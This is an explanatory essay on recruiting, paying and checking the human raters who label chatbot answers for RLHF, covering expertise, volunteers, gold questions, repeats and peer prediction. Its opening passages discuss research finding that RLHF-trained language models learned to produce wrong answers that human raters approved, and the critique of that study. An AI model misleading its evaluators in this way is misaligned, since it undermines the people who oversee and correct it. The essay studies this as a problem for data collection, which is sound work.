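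In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the increase to faults in the training set-up. In the reading task, the reward model was never given the passage, so it couldn't reward correct answers, and the system in training was given so little of the passage that it usually had to guess. When they corrected these faults and repeated one of the reading experiments with a newer language model, training made the answers more accurate. They did not repeat the study with human raters. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document.

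The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches systems to mislead people, but it doesn't change the finding that raters performed poorly even before RLHF. They misjudged more than 40% of the answers, when random guessing would have misjudged 50%. The experiment didn't vary the time limit, so it doesn't show how much another ten minutes would have helped. But a collector who gives raters three minutes for a document that takes 15 minutes to read should not expect much from hiring better readers.

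### Raters with tools

Software can replace some of that time. The Skywork protocol required raters to use a search engine for factual claims and to ask a language model to run code and check the result. They could consult other models, but the final judgement had to be their own. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues then relabelled their human-verified pairs with four methods and measured how often each reproduced the original label. They separated pairs with a fairly objective answer from those where the answer depended on taste.

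| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Language models and people, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

In the last row, the language models also saw similar pairs that people had already labelled.

The original labels are an imperfect standard for comparing methods because the people who made them could use search engines and language models. This favours methods that combine people and models, which resemble the original labelling process, over people working without models. The 93% is therefore agreement with one team's assisted judgement, and accuracy could be higher or lower. On subjective pairs, combining people and models scored only one point higher than people alone. The retrieved examples added seven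 points, perhaps because they showed the models what this small group of raters liked.

A second experiment avoids the problem by judging labels by the reward model they produce. The same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs, each under different conditions, and the researchers scored the resulting reward models on public benchmarks. The starting score was 71.0. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points. Adding a task description and guidelines written for each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, which included tools, increased it to 3.2.

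The raters were the same people throughout, so their subject knowledge hardly changed. The guidelines added 0.7 points and the tools a further 2.1. Scores on the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain from the guidelines could be chance, but the gain from the tools probably isn't. A matching test with specialists would show whether subject knowledge adds anything once a rater has good tools, but nobody ran one.

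Tools also make it harder to know whether a label reflects the rater's judgement or a model's. To save time, the Skywork team had language models mark many objective responses as correct or incorrect before a person saw them. A rater in a hurry could accept the mark without checking it. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, the company has caught some of them doing it. One safeguard is to record the rater's own choice before showing her the model's label. If she nearly always switches to the model's label when the two differ, her final choice adds little information to it.

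### What expertise costs

Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, collected hourly rates in 2026. Most of them come from Mercor, which has an interest in making the work look well paid.

| Type of rater | Hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 |
| Average AI trainer across the industry | $31 |
| Lawyers, as advertised by Mercor | $60–150 |
| Finance experts, as advertised by Mercor | $60–180 |
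| Average across Mercor's experts | $111 |
| Physicians, as advertised by Mercor | $110–250 |

Workers may receive much less. Dagens PS also cites a company that promised Swedish-speaking raters at least €26 an hour, while people on LinkedIn reported earning as little as €3. Mercor's chief executive puts demand for its experts at three to four times what the company can supply, so even high pay may not be enough to secure the most sought-after raters. Volunteers who know their subject are another source of expertise, but relying on them also has problems.

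Experts on these platforms often seem to work short hours. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At the average rate of $111 an hour, that is about 1.2 hours of work a day.

The price of a label depends as much on how long it takes as on the hourly rate. Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimate that each of their labels cost between $0.10 and $0.70, enough to buy 12 to 81 seconds of an average trainer's time. Five minutes would cost $2.58 at the same rate and $9.25 at the average Mercor expert's rate.

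### Nine ordinary labels or one expert label

Suppose a collector has questions with right answers. An expert answers 90% of them correctly and a general rater 70%. If general raters make their mistakes independently, the probability that a majority of $n$ of them is right, for odd $n$, is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{\,n-k}.$$

Three raters reach 78.4%, five reach 83.7%, seven reach 87.4% and nine reach 90.1%. It therefore takes nine general raters to match one expert.

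If each judgement takes five minutes, nine general raters at the average trainer's pay cost $23.25, two and a half times the $9.25 for one expert at average expert pay. Even a physician at the top rate of $250 an hour costs less, at $20.83. General raters are cheaper than the average expert only at the bottom of the pay range, where nine people at $12 an hour cost $9.00. On a question that needs no special knowledge, a general rater may be as accurate as the expert, in which case one label is enough.

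The calculation relies on reasoning from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, and it fails when raters share a misconception. Suppose that one question in five has a tempting wrong answer, so only 30% of general raters get it right, while 80% get each of the other questions right. Their average accuracy is still 70%. A majority vote of nine raters is then right on 98% of the ordinary questions but only 10% of the tempting ones, or 80% overall. Adding raters barely helps. Accuracy peaks just below 81% with thirteen raters and then falls back towards 80%, because the majority of a larger group is more likely to choose the tempting answer.

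In Wen and colleagues' study, readers approved 70.2% of the wrong answers from a model trained by RLHF with the Chatbot Arena reward. If every wrong answer were equally convincing, a majority vote of nine such readers would approve about 90% of them.

General raters score 70% on average in both versions of the example, so an average score on test questions can't show whether their mistakes are scattered or shared. The collector can find out which by giving nine general raters the same 100 questions, whose answers several experts have already settled together. If the mistakes are scattered, the majority answer will be wrong on about 10 questions. If it is wrong on about 20, and those questions have a subject in common, she can send questions on that subject to experts and leave the rest with the general raters.

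## Choosing between paid and volunteer raters

The experts and general raters in these calculations all worked for pay, but some people with the right knowledge will rate for free. An amateur astronomer may enjoy searching telescope data for planets, and a recovering alcoholic may want to help others find a support group. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) defines volunteers as people who help without pay or obligation, which excludes students who label data as coursework. Volunteers and paid raters choose different tasks and stop for different reasons, so they may label the same items differently.

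### Motives and the choices they affect

Extrinsic motivation comes from a reward outside the task, usually money, while intrinsic motivation comes from the task itself, for instance because the rater finds it interesting or believes in its purpose. The boundary isn't sharp, and papers draw it differently. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) gives a worker's status as an example of an intrinsic incentive, but *Role of Intrinsic Motivation in User Interface Design to Enhance Worker Performance* (Kaveti and Akbar, 2020) counts respect from others as extrinsic. Many raters probably have both kinds of motive, as a physician might who is paid to rate a chatbot's answers and also enjoys catching its mistakes.

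Motivation affects whether raters take part, how much effort they make on each item, and when they stop. In the attentiveness model, more effort raises $\eta$, the share of comparisons a rater judges with care. Joining and stopping change how many labels each person contributes, so a dataset's average accuracy can rise even if everyone's $\eta$ stays the same.

### Volunteers who drop out

In *Quizz*, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014) describe a website that collected facts from unpaid visitors. They advertised quizzes on subjects such as disease symptoms and film directors, and included questions with known answers to measure each visitor's knowledge. In September 2013, 11,825 people clicked on an advertisement and 4,091 of them answered at least one question. Visitors who knew the subject tended to continue, while those who kept making mistakes left.

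For comparison, the researchers hired workers through two online marketplaces. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned five cents a question, and those on oDesk earned $5 to $15 an hour. Both groups could also earn a bonus for good performance. The paid workers generally did little better than chance, and the best of them answered 68% correctly. People who did badly kept submitting answers under both pay schemes.

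Self-selection alone can produce a large difference of this kind. Suppose 100 people take a quiz with two options per question. Half of them know the subject and answer 90% correctly, and the other half guess. If everyone is paid to answer 20 questions, 70% of the answers are right. Now suppose nobody is paid, and each person has a 50% chance of leaving after any wrong answer. Those who know the subject answer 20 questions on average, and those who guess answer four. The share of right answers rises to 83%, although nobody has learned anything or made more effort.

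The volunteers in the study probably also knew more than the paid workers to begin with. Google's advertising system learned to show the medical quizzes on health sites such as Mayo Clinic and HealthLine, whereas the paid workers came from general marketplaces. When Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich ran two campaigns for the same quiz on the same budget, the one aimed at the quiz's subject brought in 2,866 answers and the one with broader keywords brought in 279. To isolate the effect of pay, they would have had to recruit everyone through the same advertisement and pay a randomly chosen half.

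Advertising for volunteers cost $441 across eight quizzes and brought in 37,636 answers. That is just over a cent per answer, compared with at least five cents on Mechanical Turk.

The site's feedback also affected how much volunteers participated. Showing the correct answer after each question increased the number of answers by about 15%, while only telling people whether they were right had no significant effect. Showing a running total of correct answers increased participation by about 9% but slightly lowered a score that combined quantity and accuracy, apparently because it encouraged weaker visitors too.

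This kind of self-selection works best when people can tell that they are doing badly. A volunteer who compares two chatbot answers usually gets no feedback on how well she is doing. She may leave because she is bored or stay because she is enjoying herself, so whether she stays is not good evidence of her accuracy.

### Telling raters what the work is for

Paid raters may also care about the purpose of their work. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested this on 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India who did not know they were in an experiment. Everyone did the same task, marking the centres of 90 cells in a medical image. They earned ten cents for the first image and a cent less for each one after that, down to a minimum of two cents, and could stop after any image.

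The researchers randomly gave each worker one of three descriptions of the job. They told the first group that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, and the second group only that they were marking "objects of interest". They told the third group the same thing as the second, but added that their work would be discarded.

| | Described as useful | Unexplained | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
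| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Coarse quality: cells marked within five pixels of the centre | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Fine quality: cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Only some of these differences are statistically significant. Workers who heard that the work was useful were more likely than those who got no explanation to take part (p < 0.05) and to label five or more images (p < 0.001), but they weren't significantly more accurate. Workers who knew that the researchers would discard their labels had significantly lower fine quality (p < 0.001), but the number who labelled five or more images didn't change significantly. Their participation was also lower, though not quite significantly (p = 0.057). Chandler and Kapelner tested fine quality and report similar results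 for the coarse measure.

The table weights every worker equally, but the tests of quality weighted every image equally, so people who labelled many images had more influence on the tests. Weighted by image, fine quality was 7.2 percentage points lower when workers knew their labels would not be used, about twice the 3.7-point gap in the table. This suggests that the workers in that group who labelled the most images were especially careless. The larger figure matters more to a collector, who trains on labels rather than on worker averages.

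Self-selection might also explain part of the drop in quality, but not all of it, if conscientious workers were the ones who left when they heard the warning. If the warning drove some people away and persuaded nobody to stay, the additional people who left, 3.9% of the group, would have needed an average fine quality of 134% to account for the gap in the table. That is impossible, so some of those who stayed must have taken less care.

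They may have done so because nobody was going to check their labels, rather than because the work seemed pointless. In a survey after the task, they did not rate it significantly less meaningful than workers who were given no explanation did. The experiment's evidence that explaining a task's purpose brings in more labels is therefore stronger than its evidence that explaining the purpose makes labels more accurate.

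Kaveti and Akbar found higher accuracy when they told Mechanical Turk workers how labelling underwater photographs would help protect marine life. But they also gave the same workers a practice test and admitted only those who passed, so the improvement could have come from the training or the screening instead.

### The same task with and without pay

In the Planet Hunters project, volunteers examine records of a star's brightness for the small dips that a planet causes when it passes in front. For *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) offered Mechanical Turk workers 1,000 records that volunteers had already examined, 250 of which contained simulated planets. In the main experiment, 356 workers each saw a random selection and examined as many records as they liked, up to a limit. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to be paid per dip marked, per record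 examined or per minute worked, at rates chosen to give similar hourly earnings.

| Payment | Earnings per hour | Seconds per record | Marks per record | Marks that were correct | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (volunteers) | none | not comparable | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| About 2 cents per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| About 3 cents per record | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
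| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

The volunteers found the most dips, but workers paid by the minute had the highest share of correct marks. How people were paid mattered about as much as whether they were paid at all. Workers paid per mark made about 50% more marks than the volunteers, many of them wrong, so paying raters for each error they flag in AI output is likely to produce more false alarms. Workers paid per record, as is usual on Mechanical Turk, worked fastest and missed the most dips.

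The volunteers' accuracy also depended less on difficulty. On the easiest records, a smaller share of their marks were correct than among workers paid per record or per minute. On the hardest records, a larger share were correct than among workers paid per record or per mark. Planet Hunters attracts both people who visit once and keen amateurs who write their own analysis software, which could explain this pattern. The comparison isn't exact because the volunteers had a different tutorial and their version of the site asked extra questions.

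Many paid workers stopped because they worried about the quality of their work. Some feared that Mao and colleagues would reject it, which would have made it harder to get other jobs on the platform, and some wanted to avoid supplying bad data. Paid workers who believe that poor work has consequences can therefore drop out when they think they are doing badly, as the Quizz volunteers did.

Knowledge of the community made a larger difference when raters checked information about Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) meetings on regional websites (Rubya, Numainville and Yarosh, 2020, *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation*). These sites also list picnics, office hours and committee meetings, which members can tell apart from ordinary meetings more easily than outsiders can. Some raters were general Mechanical Turk workers. Others were Mechanical Turk workers who said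 they belonged to a twelve-step programme such as AA and answered three screening questions. The volunteers came from InTheRooms, an online recovery community.

| | General paid workers | Paid workers who said they were members | Volunteers from the recovery site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising pages that list meetings | 56.4% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Checking a meeting's day, time and address | 71.5% | 73.5% | 76.9% |
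| Spotting meetings that software had missed | 79.8% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Time to recruit | about a week | two weeks | two months |
| Total cost per person | $3.13 | $3.18 | $13.33 |

The volunteers were significantly more accurate than both paid groups at recognising pages, and significantly more accurate than the general workers at checking details. The groups did not differ significantly at spotting missed meetings, which mostly required a rater to draw a box around an entry. The volunteers were the most expensive group because Rubya and colleagues paid $6,000 to advertise on the recovery site for two months.

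The page task's scoring left out pages that raters marked "not sure", which favoured the volunteers because they chose this option for 9.5% of pages, compared with 2.1% for general workers. Even if every "not sure" counts as a wrong answer, the volunteers still lead by about 65% to 55%.

Part of the 11.6-point difference between the volunteers and the paid members may come from how well each method of recruitment found real AA members, rather than from pay itself. The volunteers had no financial reason to lie about being members, but some of the paid workers may have done so. AA members make up only about 0.4% of Americans, yet 480 of the 660 workers who tried the screening questions passed, and a non-member could have looked up the answer to the one factual question online. Lack of time doesn't explain the difference, since the paid members spent nearly as long on the page task as the volunteers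 did.

### Volunteers and users as AI raters

Questions about planets or meeting times have right answers, so self-selection can help by removing inaccurate raters. When the goal is to measure a population's opinion, self-selection can distort the result even if every label is sincere.

Volunteers for the OpenAssistant project wrote and rated conversations to help train a freely available chatbot. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that 270 contributors answered a survey about themselves. Most were men, though their education and reasons for contributing varied widely, and about 40% had never worked on an open-source project. More than 95% were glad to have contributed, but the survey went out on the project's Discord channel, so it was more likely to reach people who were still active. Such a group may judge computer code well, but it may not share the public's view of what is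 polite.

Pay doesn't guarantee a representative group of raters either. Google's researchers used both volunteers and crowd workers to develop an early conversational model. *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges that the crowd workers might not reflect the model's users, partly because people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented.

Some researchers turn to volunteers because paid workers lose interest. For *MG-ShopDial* (2023), a collection of conversations between shoppers and assistants, the researchers first tried a crowdsourcing platform. Some workers left when replies were slow, and others wrote very short messages or went off topic. The researchers then recruited and trained 21 volunteers from their social and professional circles. They did not run a controlled comparison, and both the training and the personal connection could have improved the conversations.

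Public voting sites have less control over who takes part. A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, sees answers from two AI systems and votes for the better one. Because visitors choose the questions, the votes reflect the interests of people who like to test chatbots, which may differ from those of most users. A developer's supporters also have a reason to cheat, because a high ranking is good publicity. The site hides the systems' names until after the vote, but a voter might recognise a system's style or trick it into revealing who made it.

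If two equally good systems have 500 votes each and supporters of one add 100 votes for it, its share rises to 54.5%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.18 in a Bradley–Terry fit. If 100 careless voters chose at random instead, the systems would on average stay tied.

Ratings in chat products come from people with real questions. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users donated about 138,000 ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers also offered them a dollar for the record of which responses they had rated. Their purposes included help with decisions (67%), entertainment and casual conversation (46%) and medical advice (45%). A user who asks about a symptom may not know whether the answer is right. The donors were also heavier users than most, because the researchers required at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days.

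Most of the bias in clicks may come from users who never click. In the earlier example, 70 people in 100 preferred a blunt answer and 30 a gentle one. If those who prefer the gentle answer are three times as likely to click, 56% of the clicks will favour it. Collecting more clicks would not correct this. Statistical methods can estimate how attentive users are when they click, but not the opinions of people who never click. A developer could learn those opinions by asking a random sample of users directly, and perhaps paying them to answer.

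### The conditions of paid rating

Pay motivates raters more predictably than enthusiasm does, but paid work is often unstable. For its report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America union worked with the advocacy group TechEquity to survey 160 data workers in the United States and interview 15. The median pay was $15 an hour, and the median paid time was 29 hours a week. About two-thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median pay and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

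Workers also described conditions that could directly affect their labels. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey may over-represent dissatisfied workers, who have more reason to answer a union's questions.

Better-paid professionals report similar problems. In 2026, the Turkish news site bianet interviewed a communications specialist it calls Victoria, who evaluated AI outputs through a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that took longer. The number of workers on the project tripled. Her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks. She spent much of that time refreshing the screen, hoping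 for a task. Another worker, Deniz, lost his job when a project for the Russian company Yandex ended without notice after two years.

These accounts are good evidence of what some workers experience, but they do not measure the effect on labels. Communications Workers of America argues that workers' lack of control over their work makes AI systems riskier, but it relies on workers' reports, not tests of their accuracy. The best evidence comes from related experiments. Wen and colleagues' readers made many mistakes when they had three minutes to read a long passage, though the researchers did not vary the time limit. Mao and colleagues' workers missed more dips when they were paid per record than when they were paid per minute.

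Unstable work may also drive away the most skilled raters first, if they have the best alternatives. Victoria left because she thought her time would be better spent looking for consulting work or a permanent job. Among the Quizz volunteers, by contrast, the weakest left. A developer could test whether instability drives away skilled raters by giving a random half of its raters guaranteed hours and more time per task, then comparing the two halves' accuracy and how many of their best raters stayed.

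Explaining the work's purpose may not help much in these conditions. Chandler and Kapelner could tell their workers that they were helping medical researchers. But in the union's survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed it would replace their own.

### Matching raters to tasks

Few studies compare paid and unpaid raters directly, and none of those described here tested them on pairs of chatbot answers. The table is therefore a guide to which raters a collector might try first in a pilot.

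| Task | Raters to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts that anyone can look up | Paid crowd workers | People who do badly may keep going |
| Facts that require professional knowledge | Paid experts, or volunteers recruited through specialist sites | Credentials may be false, and volunteers may be slow to recruit |
| Customs or information specific to a community | Volunteers from that community | Advertising can cost more than wages |
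| Applying a developer's written rules | Contractors with paid training | Short time limits may encourage guessing |
| Large amounts of dull or distressing work | Paid raters with stable hours | Raters with better alternatives may leave |
| The opinion of a whole population | A paid sample chosen to match that population | People who refuse may hold different views |
| Whether an answer met a user's own need | Users of the product | Few may click, and satisfied users may be wrong about the facts |
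| Public rankings of AI systems | Visitors to a voting site, with checks for coordinated votes | Supporters may cheat, and visitors' questions may be unusual |

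## Testing raters during the work and tying pay to the results

An entry test shows how well a rater can work, but a collector has to keep checking to find out how carefully she is working three weeks later. The usual methods are to slip in gold questions, which have known answers, to have an expert label some of the same items, and to show the rater items she has already labelled. The collector can also base pay on the results, which gives raters a reason to take care but also a reason to look for ways to pass the checks without working carefully.

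### Gold questions, audits and repeats

The collector makes gold questions by taking items from the real task, having several experts answer each one separately, and keeping those on which they agree. The collector then mixes them unpredictably into the work and records how many each rater gets right, a score that reflects both skill and attention. Raters can spot gold questions that are repeated or much easier than the rest of the work, and they can share the answers in chat groups, so the collector must keep adding new ones. Gold questions are unsuitable for matters of taste.

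In an expert audit, the collector draws a random sample of a rater's finished work and has an expert label it without seeing the rater's answers. Raters can't tell which items will be audited, because the collector chooses them after the work is done. But experts are expensive, and when the two labels differ, the expert may be wrong or may have different taste.

To run repeats, the collector shows the rater some of her earlier items again, preferably days later and with the two responses in reverse order. Nobody has to know the right answer, so repeats suit tasks on which people legitimately disagree. But a rater who remembers her earlier choice can copy it without reading anything, and repeats don't reveal false beliefs such as the one about Zuma.

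| What the rater does | Gold questions | Expert audits | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | Low score | Low agreement | Matches about half the time |
| Always picks the longer answer | Low score only if longer answers are often wrong | Low agreement only if the expert often prefers the shorter answer | Always matches |
| Always clicks the left-hand answer | About half right, if positions are random | About half agree, if positions are random | Never matches, if the order is reversed |
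| Judges carefully but holds a false belief | Low score on that subject | Low agreement on that subject | Usually matches |
| Judges carefully but has unusual taste | Little effect on factual questions | Low agreement | Usually matches |
| Copies a chatbot | As accurate as the chatbot | Agrees as often as the chatbot would | Usually matches |

Combining the methods helps identify why a rater makes errors. A rater who does badly on gold questions but answers repeated questions consistently probably lacks knowledge or relies on a shortcut, and trying harder in the same way won't help her. If she does badly on both, she is probably guessing.

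### How much one check reveals

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare audits with repeats using their attentiveness model, in which $\eta$ is the share of comparisons a rater judges with care. Suppose that, for a given pair, a careful rater chooses the first response with probability $p$ and the expert chooses it with probability $p_e$. The chance that they agree is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

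Averaged over many pairs, this becomes $(1+c\eta)/2$, where $c$ is the average of $4(p-\tfrac{1}{2})(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2})$. $c$ measures how clear the preferences are and how much the rater and the expert share them. If both would choose the same response 90% of the time, $c$ is 0.64, and a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert on 82% of items. If both would choose it only 60% of the time, $c$ is 0.04 and she agrees on 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. If they tend to prefer opposite responses, $c$ is negative, and taking more care lowers her agreement with the expert.

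For repeats, the chance that a rater matches her earlier label is

$$P(\text{match}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2},$$

where $\delta$ (delta) measures how inconsistent she is even when careful. With $\delta = 0.1$, a careful rater changes her answer on 5% of repeats. The quantity $1-\delta$ does the same job as $c$ does in an audit, so repeats reveal more than audits whenever $1-\delta$ is larger than $c$.

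Gold questions follow the same pattern. If careful raters get 95% of them right, then $c = 0.9$, the same as for repeats with $\delta = 0.1$.

### How many checks a collector needs

Suppose the collector wants to distinguish a fully attentive rater from one who guesses on a fifth of her comparisons ($\eta = 0.8$). She accepts a 5% risk of failing the attentive rater and a 5% risk of passing the other. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates at which the two raters pass a single check, she needs approximately

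$$n = \frac{1.645^2\left(\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

checks. The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off 5% of a bell curve.

| Type of check | $c$ or $1-\delta$ | Pass rate at $\eta = 0.8$ | Pass rate at $\eta = 1$ | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats on which careful raters match 95% of the time, or gold questions they get right 95% of the time | 0.90 | 86% | 95% | 107 |
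| Audits of very clear pairs | 0.81 | 82% | 91% | 190 |
| Audits of ordinary pairs | 0.30 | 62% | 65% | 2,800 |
| Repeats on which careful raters match 68% of the time | 0.36 | 64% | 68% | 1,900 |

With 107 repeats, the collector would pass a rater who gave the same answer both times on at least 98 of them. At five minutes an item and the average trainer's pay of $31 an hour, the repeats would cost about $276 per rater. An audit of 2,800 ordinary pairs at the average Mercor expert's rate would cost about $26,000.

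The audit needs so many items partly because a single expert's label is noisy. The value $c = 0.3$ arises if the rater and the expert each choose the more popular response about 77% of the time. If the collector knew which response was more popular, perhaps from a large panel, and compared the rater's labels with that, she would need about 680 items instead of 2,800. She could also audit only very clear pairs, but a rater who pays attention to easy pairs may still guess on hard ones.

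The figure of 107 assumes that the collector knows $\delta$ and that each repeat is independent of the others. If the collector assumes $\delta = 0.1$ but the items are harder and the true value is 0.3, a fully attentive rater will match herself only 85% of the time and will probably be mistaken for a careless one. A pilot with trusted raters would give a better estimate of $\delta$. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that $\delta$ can be much larger than 0.1, since it implies $\delta = 0.64$ if those participants were fully attentive.

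The formula for repeats also assumes that a rater who was careful the first time is careful the second time. If she decides separately each time whether to pay attention, both labels are careful only $\eta^2$ of the time. For a rater with $\eta = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the two labels then match 79% of the time instead of 86%, and about 41 repeats are enough to identify her.

Liu, Wang and colleagues give a lower estimate for audits than 2,800 items. They calculated the smallest total error that any test could achieve with $n$ audited items, which is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-nD}$, where $D$ measures how different the two raters' labels look. On three preference datasets, PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra, it took 100 to 500 items to reduce this minimum to what they considered a reasonable level. On Skywork's data, where one response is usually clearly better, it took far fewer. A real audit would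 need more items, because the calculation uses the exact probability that people would prefer each response, which no auditor knows.

Even by the optimistic figure, if a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the company would have to check a few hundred of them. It could instead hire the experts to do the labelling, as Liu, Wang and colleagues point out, but it would then need a way to check the experts' labels.

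They recommend repeats, especially for datasets such as PKU in which most pairs are close to an even split. Whether repeats work better there depends on why the split is even. If half of the raters firmly prefer one response and half the other, each will stick to her choice, so repeats are informative although an expert's opinion is not. But if everyone is undecided, careful raters will change their answers about as often as careless ones, and neither method will distinguish them. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small, and used 0.02 in their main simulations of pay.

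### Raters who use chatbots

A rater who gives her work to a chatbot can pass all of these tests without reading anything. Developers are then paying for human judgement but getting a chatbot's, which they might have been able to get themselves for much less.

For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and a third source shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and very fast work. Under their instructions, they may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, or explain their suspicions, because that would help people hide their AI use. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used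 AI to complete a task.

These accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. This figure counts researchers, not workers, and some of the other 56 may have missed such answers. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions.

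The researchers' most common clues that someone had used AI were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. A pairwise comparison produces no writing, so a collector can check only the rater's speed and choices. A rater who copies a chatbot's answer can hide the speed by waiting before clicking.

Monitoring raters' screens is another option. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("'Inbreeding' in artificial intelligence") relays New Scientist interviews with AI trainers who use chatbots. One of them, Bob, broke the rules himself before his employer promoted him to catch others. His company's software took screenshots at random moments, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab. A rater could avoid detection by using a second computer or a phone. Another trainer, Carol, began using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines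 because she was terrified of losing her income. Strict tests can therefore push anxious raters towards the behaviour the collector wants to prevent.

A collector could run popular chatbots on her gold questions and keep some that the chatbots get wrong but the experts are sure about. A handful of these would expose a rater who copied every answer from a chatbot, though not one who copied occasionally. The collector would also need to check how ordinary raters do on these questions, because people may make the same mistakes as the chatbots.

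Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and reported either choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. In the attentiveness model, random choices lower $\eta$, but deliberate reversals can push a rater's score on gold questions below 50%. Repeated questions would not catch someone who consistently picks the worse response.

The person who passed the entry test may not be the one doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and similar companies. If someone buys an account, its earlier test results measure the seller's skill. A sudden change in accuracy or in the subjects a rater knows well could reveal the sale, but only if the collector keeps testing.

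### Scoring raters against one another

Peer prediction scores each rater by comparing her answers with other raters', without gold questions or experts. If it rewarded only agreement, everyone could earn full marks by always clicking the left-hand answer. A common version prevents this by taking the rate at which raters agree on the same question and subtracting the rate at which they agree on different questions, where any match is a coincidence. Raters who always click left agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero.

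The method fails when raters can coordinate their answers by doing something easier than the task. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) consider raters who all consult the same chatbot. Their answers match more closely than those of honest raters, so they earn higher scores. To correct this, the collector gets her own labels from a chatbot and compares raters' answers only across questions that the chatbot labelled the same way.

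Suppose two possible answers are equally common. Suppose also that careful raters and the chatbot are each right 80% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question.

| | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary peer prediction, careful raters | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
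| Ordinary peer prediction, chatbot users | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Corrected version, careful raters | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| Corrected version, chatbot users | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The corrected version rewards raters only for what they add to the chatbot's answer. In principle, a collector could correct for other shortcuts the same way, for instance by grouping questions by which response is longer.

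Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI responses, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some raters with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% usually gave the most common answer. The corrected method scored a real rater higher than a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for ordinary peer prediction and 65% for simple agreement. In the worst tenth of simulated crowds, ordinary peer prediction did so 43% of the time or less, so it tended to rank cheats above real raters.

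In that test, the collector and the cheats used the same model. When they used different models, the two models' answers often remained correlated after the correction, which weakens the method. The simulated cheats were also crude. A rater who forms her own opinion and then selectively combines it with the chatbot's might go undetected.

Because the method rewards agreement with others, it also gives low scores to honest raters with unusual opinions. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a rater, but not enough reason to dismiss her.

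### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Careful work takes effort that the company can't observe, a problem that economists call moral hazard. If pay is fixed and nobody checks the work, a rater who cares only about earning money and avoiding effort will do as little as possible.

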